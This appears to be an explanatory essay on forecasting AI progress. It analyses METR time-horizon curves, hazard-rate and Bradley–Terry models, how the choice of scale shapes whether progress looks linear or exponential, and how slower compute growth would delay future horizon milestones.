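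Ord plotted his curve over METR's data for six AI systems. He judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve while using one adjustable number per system instead of two, though he didn't run a formal comparison. His model makes the 80% horizons 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizons, but in METR's data they are four to six times shorter. Part of the difference may come from METR's method. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its fitted curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks, which tends to make it too shallow. That lowers the 80% horizons and raises the 50% horizons.

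### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

A constant hazard fits the people METR timed less well than it fits the AI systems. The people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would predict success on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes. He also noted that the group mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

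Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard extension of Ord's model that lets the hazard change over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon h, it is:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rises during the task if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1, so in the second case an AI that gets through the early part becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable systems had lower hazards overall but not lower values of κ. He warns that the data are limited and both parameters are estimated from the same few results.

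This changed Ord's mind. In February 2026 he wrote, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He found it convincing that κ came out below 1 for every system. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. He was still puzzled by the result for Claude Opus 4.5. It had a very long 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% horizon, so he expected its κ to be close to the human value, but the estimate was similar to those for other AI systems.

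κ can also come out below 1 because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an AI, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. Each task has a constant hazard. Overall, the AI succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict 4% success on four-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 25%, because the AI still completes half of the easy ones. Averaging the two kinds makes the hazard seem to fall during a task, even though it stays constant in each one.

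*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations. When the curve's slope is below 1, a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task can produce exactly the same curve, given the right spread of difficulty across tasks, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. A Weibull fit with κ below 1 only sets a lower limit on the true value, which could still be above 1.

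Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the AI should succeed on both one-hour runs as often as it succeeds on a single two-hour run. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task that matches two one-hour runs is longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter.

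In METR's data, an AI that attempts the same task several times usually gets the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would have been if the runs were independent draws from the fitted curve. An AI that has passed a task once will usually pass it again, so requiring a second success lowers its success rate only slightly. Zhao cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon became about 2.4 times shorter when the AI had to succeed in four runs out of four. With a constant hazard, it would have become four times shorter.

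Zhao found no AI for which these comparisons clearly pointed to a falling hazard. They pointed to a rising hazard for the five leading models in the older of METR's two public data sets. GPT-5, for example, succeeded twice on one-hour tasks about as often as it succeeded once on 74-minute tasks. In the newer data set, the comparisons pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people rather than from METR's estimates.

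Zhao's method assumes that repeated runs of a given task are independent, and that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones. The data can't confirm either assumption. The paper has a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and drafting and reports checking the results personally.

Even if the rising hazard is real, it has two possible explanations. Mistakes may compound as a task goes on, as they did for the models without reasoning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, or tasks may become harder for an AI faster than they become longer for a person. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run an AI repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths, which METR's data don't include. The evidence that led Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard therefore can't show whether the hazard falls within a task, but Zhao's results don't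 restore Ord's original model either.

### A long task as hard as its hardest part

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton argues that a longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard subtask. He approximates the difficulty of the whole task by the difficulty of that subtask, instead of assuming that risk accumulates over the task.

His model works like a lottery. The task draws a set of random numbers, one for each unit of its length, and the AI draws another set, whose size represents its ability. The AI succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own. Every number drawn is equally likely to be the highest, so the AI's chance is its share of the draws. If the AI's horizon h is the task length at which both sides draw equally many numbers, then for a task of length t:

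p = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's formula with the slope β equal to 1. Hilton's model produces METR's curve exactly and predicts one of its two parameters, while Ord's produces a curve that only resembles it. Hilton's model also puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hilton compared the predicted slope of 1 with METR's fits for 14 AI systems. The fitted slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86, while the ability estimates varied far more. He attributes the shortfall to errors in the human timings, which flatten the fitted curve. Humans had a slope of only 0.56, which the model doesn't explain.

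In this account of exponential growth, the horizon is proportional to the number of draws the AI gets, and the logarithm of the horizon behaves like an Elo rating, which is used to predict chess players' results against each other. If an AI's rating rises by the same number of points every year, its horizon therefore grows exponentially. This account doesn't involve accuracy per step.

Hilton considers both models incomplete. Ord's constant hazard leaves out an AI system's ability to recover from small errors, and Hilton's own model leaves out the chance that it fails on something easier than the hardest part. In a reply, Ord called his model a first approximation that he expected others to beat. He thought a more natural model would have the AI face a series of challenges of varying difficulty and need to pass them all. Ord's model would then be the extreme case in which every challenge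 is equally hard, and Hilton's the extreme case in which only the hardest matters. Hilton agreed that the ideal model would combine the two ideas, but thought the data were too noisy to estimate the extra parameters.

### Horizons at high reliability

The choice of model makes little difference to forecasts of the 50% horizon, because the data constrain the curves best there, but it matters a great deal for work that needs a high success rate. The table applies each model to an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour.

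| Model | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard (Ord, 2025) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Hardest subtask (Hilton) | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |
| METR's curve with a slope of 0.86 | 12 minutes | 17 seconds | 14% |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. On the curves fitted to real systems, the gap at 99% between the last two models is wider than in the table. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve.

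Existing data don't show which of those two is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI systems and METR's curve for seven others. He estimates that measuring failure rates as low as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks, but METR has 228.

High-reliability horizons also depend on whether they describe a typical task of a given length or the average over all such tasks. An AI might have an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task but a much lower average success rate across all one-hour tasks, because some are far harder than others. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), finds that accounting for this spread in difficulty changes 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

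These differences change the forecast dates. Suppose the horizon doubles every 122 days and the success curve keeps its shape as AI improves. If the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon of the AI in the table reaches one hour after 6.1 doublings, or two years. With the Weibull curve, it takes 10.2 doublings, or about three years and five months.

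## Why the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on another

When an AI's error rate halves every year, a chart of its accuracy flattens, while a chart of the length of tasks it can manage curves upward.

Fuel economy works the same way. Suppose each new version of a car needs one gallon less to cover 100 miles, going from 5 gallons to 4, then 3, then 2. Those versions get 20, 25, 33 and 50 miles per gallon. The improvement is steady in gallons per 100 miles but speeds up in miles per gallon.

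### Relabelling the axis

Let A be one measure of progress and B another that rises whenever A does, so that B = g(A) for some increasing function g. The chain rule of calculus gives B's rate and acceleration:

B′ = g′(A)·A′

B″ = g″(A)·(A′)² + g′(A)·A″

The term g′(A)·A″ is A's own acceleration multiplied by the slope of the relabelling. The term g″(A)·(A′)² comes from the curvature of the relabelling and grows with the square of A's rate of change. If the two terms have opposite signs, the second can outweigh the first, so that progress accelerates on one scale and decelerates on the other.

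When A rises in a straight line, A″ is zero and only the curvature term is left. B then accelerates if g curves upward, as an exponential does, and slows down if g curves downward, as a logarithm does. When A grows exponentially as e^(kt) and B is its natural logarithm, the two terms, −k² and +k², cancel, so B rises in a straight line.

Any curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line if you label each level with the date on which AI reached it. So a claim that AI progress is linear or exponential is incomplete without a scale, and it's only interesting if there is a reason to prefer that scale to others.

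### Chess ratings, odds and win rates

Chess has several natural scales for the same improvement. On the Elo scale, if we leave draws aside, a player rated d points above an opponent has these odds of winning:

odds = 10^(d/400)

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so odds of 3 mean a 75% chance. An extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, and an extra 120 roughly doubles them. The table follows a chess program that gains 100 points a year and always plays the same opponent, whose rating never changes.

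| Year | Rating relative to the opponent | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | −200 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 8 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 12 | +800 | 100 | 99% |
| 16 | +1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The rating follows a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, by 78% a year. The chance of winning follows an S-curve, which speeds up until year 4 and slows down afterwards.

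Ord uses chess to make this point in his paper on intelligence explosions. Some papers measure chess AI in Elo and claim that it has improved only linearly, unlike AI in other fields. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired contests. In that model, the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Measured by strength, the same progress is exponential. Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

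Language models have Elo-type ratings too. On the website Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In the mid-October 2026 ranking published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026), the leading model had 1,525 points and the tenth had 1,494. By the formula, voters should prefer the leader's answer to the tenth model's about 54% of the time, but the gap in points doesn't measure how much more capable the leader is.

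### Benchmark scores near zero

A benchmark score behaves like the chance of winning in the chess table, with the test questions as the fixed opponent. Under the formula that Epoch AI uses for its index, a steady rise in a model's capability produces an S-shaped score. If capability rises by v points a year on a benchmark with slope α, then at a score of S the score itself is rising by:

dS/dt = αv·S·(1 − S)

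The product S(1 − S) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.005 at a score of 0.5% or 99.5%. Steady progress therefore moves the score about 50 times faster at 50% than at either of the other two scores.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation, stayed at the flat lower end of the curve for the first months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test whether an AI can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves, choose goals and carry out a plan. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

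Someone who extended the raw scores in May would have predicted almost no progress, but capability can improve a lot while scores stay that low. On an S-curve, the gain in capability that raises a score from 0.1% to 0.5% would raise one from 50% to 83%, because both changes multiply the odds of success by five. The first change is too small to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

The S-curve explains only part of the jump, though. If the logarithm of the odds had risen steadily from March to September, the best score in May should have been between 1.5% and 4%. So either progress sped up over the summer even on this scale, the spring scores understated what the models could do, or the benchmark doesn't follow the formula. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers some evidence of understatement. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored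 three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but tripling a score adds at least 1.1 to the natural logarithm of the odds, about as much as an average month of progress between March and September.

The choice of scale also affects how such corrections compare with progress. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7% when it ran in a different harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The change of harness added 37 percentage points, less than the 62 gained from half a year of new models since March. In logarithms of the odds, the harness added more than the new models did, 6.4 compared with 5.8.

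### Whether anything measures capability itself

These scales all measure something definite, such as games won or questions answered, but forecasters usually want to know about something broader, which they call capability or intelligence. Critics have raised many objections to METR's chart on blogs and forums since 2025. The most far-reaching, which applies to every chart of AI progress, is that nobody has a scale of general capability on which "exponential" would mean anything.

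Different kinds of scale support different claims about growth. Finishing positions in a race give only an order, since the winner may be a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. Calendar years form an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. The 1990s were as long as the 1980s, but the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, because the zero is a convention. Length is a ratio scale, with equal steps and a real zero, so "twice as long" makes sense. Describing progress as steady or accelerating requires at least an interval scale, while giving a growth rate or a doubling time requires a ratio scale.

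The critics then argue that no existing measure is a ratio scale for capability. A higher benchmark score is evidence that an AI is more capable, but not of how much more capable it is. A score of 20% means twice as many correct answers as 10%, but a student who gets 20% in a mathematics exam is not twice as good at mathematics as one who gets 10%. In some jobs, such as flying an aircraft, nearly all the value may come from removing the last few errors, while in others, such as making scientific discoveries, even a low success rate may be very valuable.

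The Epoch Capabilities Index looks more promising because shifting its zero or stretching its unit doesn't change the ratio between two gaps. But the size of the gaps depends on the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes. On the logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% on a benchmark takes a 9% larger gain in capability than going from 50% to 90%. With the cumulative normal curve, another standard choice in educational testing, it would take a gain almost a fifth smaller.

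The critics concede that swapping one S-curve for another would change the index's overall picture only slightly. They worry more about the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in position and steepness. Benchmark developers also aim their tests at what current models can almost do. If newer tests separate models more sharply than the formula allows for, steady progress will look like a speed-up, and the critics suspect this happened in 2024.

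Critics point out that the choice of scale also matters for time horizons, even though these are measured in minutes. An AI's horizon is closely tied to the share of METR's tasks that it completes, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of roughly 6 percentage points in that share. The same progress therefore looks exponential on a chart of minutes and fairly linear on a chart of the share of tasks completed.

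The range of task lengths nearly guarantees this. If the tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from two seconds to 30 hours, they would span 15.7 doublings, with about 6.4% of the tasks in each. An AI whose horizon doubled would therefore gain about 6.4 percentage points. METR's actual tasks are less evenly spread, but the figure is close.

### Whether human time is the right ruler

None of this makes the horizon wrong. METR timed people independently of the AI systems, and it is a real discovery that AI success falls off with the logarithm of human time. The critics' final premise is about the people. They propose that the time a person needs grows exponentially with how far a task's difficulty exceeds that person's ability:

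time = e^(difficulty − ability)

If that is right, tasks whose difficulty rises in equal steps take people 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours and 8 hours. An AI that climbs those steps at a constant pace has an exponentially growing horizon, because the time people need doubles with each step.

Some of the evidence fits this. In both psychological studies of test-taking and METR's timings, people's times on the same task tend to differ by ratios rather than fixed amounts. METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors, but few people would say they were that many times as intelligent.

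But the formula doesn't determine which scale is the true one. If D stands for e^difficulty and S for e^ability, the formula becomes time = D/S. Every prediction stays the same, but a person with twice the ability S finishes in half the time, and a task with twice the difficulty D takes twice as long. An AI whose ability rises linearly on the original scale becomes exponentially more able on this one. The critics themselves treat the choice of scale as partly a matter of taste.

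They use two Anthropic models to try to show that treating capability as proportional to the horizon leads to an absurd result. METR puts the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added 426 minutes' worth of capability, more than all AI research had achieved up to and including Opus 4.5. Adding a constant to the horizon wouldn't help, because the gaps between models would stay the same.

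The arithmetic is right, and it doesn't require Opus 4.6 to have been an unusually large step, because any quantity that doubles gains as much in its latest doubling as in its whole previous history. On the 80% horizon, the critics put the same update at about 40% of all earlier progress, but a few more months of growth would bring the gain there to 100% as well.

It is harder to say whether the conclusion is absurd. When the number of transistors on a chip doubles, the new chip adds as many as the old one had in total, and nobody finds this absurd, because transistors can be counted. The same result sounds absurd for capability only to someone who already believes that capability rose in more even steps. Many people believe this, including most who have used both models, so the example is a fair warning against treating "horizon" and "capability" as synonyms.

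But the example doesn't show that the logarithmic scale is the right one, and that scale has oddities too. A horizon of zero is infinitely far down a logarithmic axis, so "everything before Opus 4.5" would be infinitely large. Going from a horizon of one millisecond to two would count as much as going from one month to two. The results on the two scales differ less if the comparison starts from a real model, such as GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was one and a half times as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 when measured in minutes, and a fifth as large when measured in doublings.

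### Equal multiples of human time

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AI systems to test its assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which they required never to fall. In their simpler version, the chance p that an AI succeeds on a task of length t satisfies:

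ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β·f(log₂ t)

Here a is the ability of that AI, β is a slope that all the AIs share, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's approach in effect assumes that f is a straight line. In a fuller version, tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, and related tasks, or repeated runs of one task, tend to have similar results.

The fitted f rises at a fairly constant slope over most of the range but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that interval, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

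To check that the bend was not an artefact of using a more flexible curve, they fitted their models on four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. Both of their versions predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures they used, though for most individual AIs the differences were too small to be sure of. The largest improvements were for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those horizons changed enough to fall outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest systems, the curved and straight versions give nearly the same results, so the finding applies more to the period around GPT-4 than to 2026.

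Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability a directly, without converting it into minutes. After they stretched and shifted this plot to match METR's chart, the two were almost identical, with one accounting for 99.6% of the variation in the other. METR's horizons for AIs in the flat region are therefore somewhat inaccurate as measures of human time, but they are good measures of how an AI does across the whole set of tasks.

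As in Hilton's model, ability here works like an Elo rating. A given increase in ability multiplies an AI's odds of success by the same factor on every task. With METR's average slope of 0.86, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.8, about the same as gaining 100 Elo points. The chess table could therefore also describe an AI whose horizon doubles once a year. The AI's rating would rise linearly, its horizon would grow exponentially, and its score on tasks of any one length would follow an S-curve.

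That gives METR's tasks something close to an interval scale, but the scale measures only success on those tasks. How it relates to general capability is still an open question, and Nguyen and Fithian don't claim to answer it. They assume, for their analysis, that the tasks represent the kind of work that matters. They also don't dispute the exponential trend in horizons.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

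One reply to the critics is that task length may be the right measure because employers pay for work by the hour. An AI that can take over tasks twice as long can therefore take over pieces of work worth twice as much. On this view, the horizon measures economic usefulness, whatever it implies about intelligence. So far, usefulness has only loosely tracked the horizon. While horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of professional programmers went from finding that AI tools slowed them down by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, that the tools sped them up by about 20%. Programmers also need time to check the AI's work.

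In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of measure depends on the user. They imagine two software engineers with AI assistants. One checks the assistant's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. The other wants to hand over the longest project the assistant can manage at an acceptable error rate. The first engineer is measuring a success rate, which can't go above 100%, so each new model eventually makes less difference than the last. Project length, which matters to the second engineer, has no upper limit, so every new model can be a large improvement.

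Their paper asks whether developers with small, fixed budgets will catch up with companies whose spending on computing power grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms help both groups, so the effective computing power of both grows exponentially, only at different speeds. Call those yearly growth factors a and b, with b larger, and let P(C) be the performance that an amount C of effective computing power buys. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap in performance closes in the long run:

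P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

They call it "mighty" if the gap does not close. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually approach that limit. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given a technical condition on how smoothly it grows. The double logarithm is the borderline because taking one logarithm of the two developers' computing power gives straight lines with different slopes. The ratio of those lines approaches a constant, so after a second logarithm the gap between them does too.

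Many meek measures are closely related to a mighty one. In chess, for example, win rate is meek and Bradley–Terry strength is mighty. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the strongest programs offer no further advantage to someone who only wants to beat people. But they can keep gaining strength against each other.

Progress on a benchmark can be measured by accuracy or by the number of nines in the accuracy, as in 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%. Fogelson and colleagues treat each word fragment in an answer as an independent step that the model has to get right. A model's prediction error falls as a power law in the computing power used to train it, and under this assumption so does the error rate on whole answers. With the exponents from one well-known study of language models, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power. Exponential growth in computing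 power therefore adds nines at a constant pace, while accuracy levels off as it approaches 100%.

In their example with METR's measure, both developers are at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The leading developer's horizon doubles every seven months, and the fixed-budget developer moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. The table shows three dates calculated from their figures.

| Years after GPT-4 | Leading horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Leading success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
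| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap widens to about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and then shrinks to less than 3. Measured in time horizons, the gap grows without limit, even when counted in doublings. Fogelson and colleagues describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the seven-month doubling time is longer than METR's recent figures. Still, two analysts could use the same results to disagree about whether small developers are catching up or falling hopelessly behind.

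The paper concludes from this that restricting a rival's access to chips can preserve a lead where unbounded performance matters, but only delays the rival where a fixed level of performance is enough. For example, if a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably guide a novice through a particular attack, that threshold is fixed, and cheap models will eventually cross it too.

### What survives a change of scale

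The order of the models is the same on every scale, since relabelling an axis never makes a lower level into a higher one. Levels that are equal on one scale are also equal on the others, so the date on which a model reaches a given level or overtakes another model doesn't change either. For example, the chess program in the table matches its opponent in year 4, whether one tracks the rating, the odds or the win rate.

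A change of scale can alter the size of a gap, the rate, the growth rate, the doubling time and the sign of the acceleration. It can also move or remove an inflection point. The win rate has one in year 4, but the rating and the odds have none. A curve that rises to infinity on a particular date still does so after some changes of scale, such as taking a logarithm, but not after a switch to a measure with an upper limit.

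This supports another reply to the critics, which is that forecasting a concrete event, such as the date when an AI first completes a given month-long project, doesn't require a scale of general capability. The critics largely agree. They recommend debating specific questions in units that suit each one, such as the number of cyberattacks that involve AI.

The choice of scale matters again when a forecaster extrapolates to get the date. Suppose someone has seen the chess program only in years 4 and 6, and wants to know when it will win 99% of its games. The win rate rose from 50% to 76%, and a straight line through those points reaches 99% late in year 7. The rating went from level to 200 points ahead, and a straight line reaches the required 798 points in year 12. The odds rose from 1 to 3.2, and a straight line reaches the required 99 around year 95. All three forecasts use the same data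 to predict the same event, and two observations can't show which line to trust.

More observations help a forecaster find the scale on which past progress has been closest to a straight line, and check whether lines drawn on it earlier predicted what happened next. The forecaster need not believe that the scale measures capability. By this standard, the logarithm of METR's horizon has done far better than the horizon itself, since a straight line through the raw minutes put GPT-4's horizon below zero.

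The scale's good record covers only the range in which it has been tested. METR's tasks stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly linear relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for an AI should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty rises little between 30 hours and a working month, a small gain in ability could carry an AI across the whole gap, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty rises sharply over that range, time horizons will stall while AI systems keep improving at the same pace on everything METR can currently measure.

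## What happens to a steady trend when its inputs grow more slowly

All the trends in AI progress described so far come from a period in which developers kept multiplying their computing power. If steady progress requires inputs that grow exponentially, progress will slow once the inputs grow more slowly, even if they keep growing.

### Logarithmic returns

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, so it triples when new methods reach the same performance with a third of the compute. Forecasters multiply the two to get effective compute.

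Suppose that every doubling of effective compute raises ability by the same amount, k:

ability = k · log₂(compute × efficiency)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the rate of progress depends on how often each input doubles:

rate = k · (doublings of compute per year + doublings of efficiency per year)

The acceleration is k times the yearly change in that sum. If both inputs grow at constant percentage rates, the acceleration is zero and ability rises in a straight line.

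The ECI roughly fits this description. Fogelson and colleagues note that the capability scale behind it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the horizon itself grows as a power of effective compute.

If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles 2.3 times. If efficiency also triples, that adds 1.6 doublings, for a total of 3.9 doublings of effective compute a year. If compute growth then falls to twofold a year while efficiency keeps tripling, the total falls to 2.6 doublings. Progress slows to about two thirds of its former pace, although effective compute still grows sixfold a year. An index that had been gaining 14 points a year would gain 9.3, and a time horizon that had been doubling every 122 days would take 184 days to double.

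The change could also be gradual. If compute grows fivefold in one year, then fourfold, threefold and twofold, it grows 120-fold over the four years. The index gains 14 points in the first year, then 12.8, 11.4 and 9.3.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figures for OpenAI's compute are more tentative than the others.

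| Input | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5x | 2.3 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x | 1.8 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | 4x | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's data-centre power, 2023 to 2025 | 3x | 1.6 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 1.3 |

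Multiplying the rows for cost and chips gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, which roughly matches the first row. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for training compute. Its data on the most recent models are sparse because the leading companies have disclosed little since early 2025.

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have lengthened, by a factor of 1.4 a year according to Epoch AI. It estimates that developers do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms than to train a model for more than about nine months, and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027. Once runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

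Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ more. It can be measured by grouping models of similar capability and tracking how quickly the compute needed to reach that level falls. Ho and colleagues used this method to check their own estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold and puts growth in total effective compute at tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. The figure in the example above is 15-fold.

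This disagreement changes the example modestly. When compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year, progress keeps 60% of its pace if efficiency doubles each year and 73% if it grows sixfold. Efficiency growth would have to rise from threefold to 7.5-fold a year to cancel the slowdown.

### Efficiency gains that depend on compute

The example assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same pace whatever happens to compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. Some new methods save the same share of compute for a model of any size, while others save a larger share the more compute a developer uses. The paper estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, growing at about 2.1-fold a year. It attributes a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, to methods that save a larger share as compute increases. The remaining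 methods contributed a factor of 2.6.

Much of what looks like a steady supply of better ideas may therefore come from developers using more compute, which makes existing ideas more effective. The size of this effect is uncertain because the measured rate of progress can seem unlimited or nonexistent, depending on which older algorithm is used as the reference.

Compute also matters for finding new methods, since researchers have to test them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model on this. They let the time horizon depend on effective compute and describe the growth of algorithmic efficiency A with a standard equation from the economics of research:

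dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Experiments push it up, while past progress pushes it down, because the easier ideas have already gone. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow equally fast:

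growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of E

If experimental compute grows half as fast, efficiency eventually grows half as fast too. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments and training take constant shares of a company's research compute. Both inputs to the time horizon, training compute and efficiency, then slow in proportion, so halving the growth rate of research compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon.

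The table compares three assumptions about efficiency. In each case, compute initially grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. The middle column assumes that 88% of the efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute growth.

| New growth in compute per year | Pace of progress if efficiency is unaffected | If 88% of efficiency gains depend on compute | If all of them do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
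| 4x | 92% | 87% | 86% |
| 2.5x | 74% | 59% | 57% |
| 2x | 66% | 46% | 43% |
| 1.4x | 53% | 25% | 21% |

The growth rate of 1.4x is roughly what better chips alone would provide if spending stopped growing. Progress would then run at half its old pace if efficiency does not depend on compute, or a fifth if it does.

### Projected delays to time horizons

The growth rates stay proportional only if the horizon is a power of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, a single slope shared by all the models explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had balanced model size and data. They estimate that doubling training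 compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the curve flattens somewhat at the top.

The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029 to 2030 rate. In this forecast, compute grows at nearly the historical pace until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

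Harder milestones slip further because more of the journey falls in the slow period. Suppose a threshold is N doublings away, the doubling time is D, and after s days it lengthens to D′. If the threshold is still ahead at that point, the slowdown delays it by:

delay = (N − s/D) · (D′ − D)

Opus 4.6 is 3.8 doublings short of the one-month threshold. If the doubling time lengthened from 122 to 184 days after one year, only 0.8 doublings would remain by then, so the slowdown would delay the threshold by 50 days. A one-year horizon, 7.4 doublings away, would be delayed by nine months.

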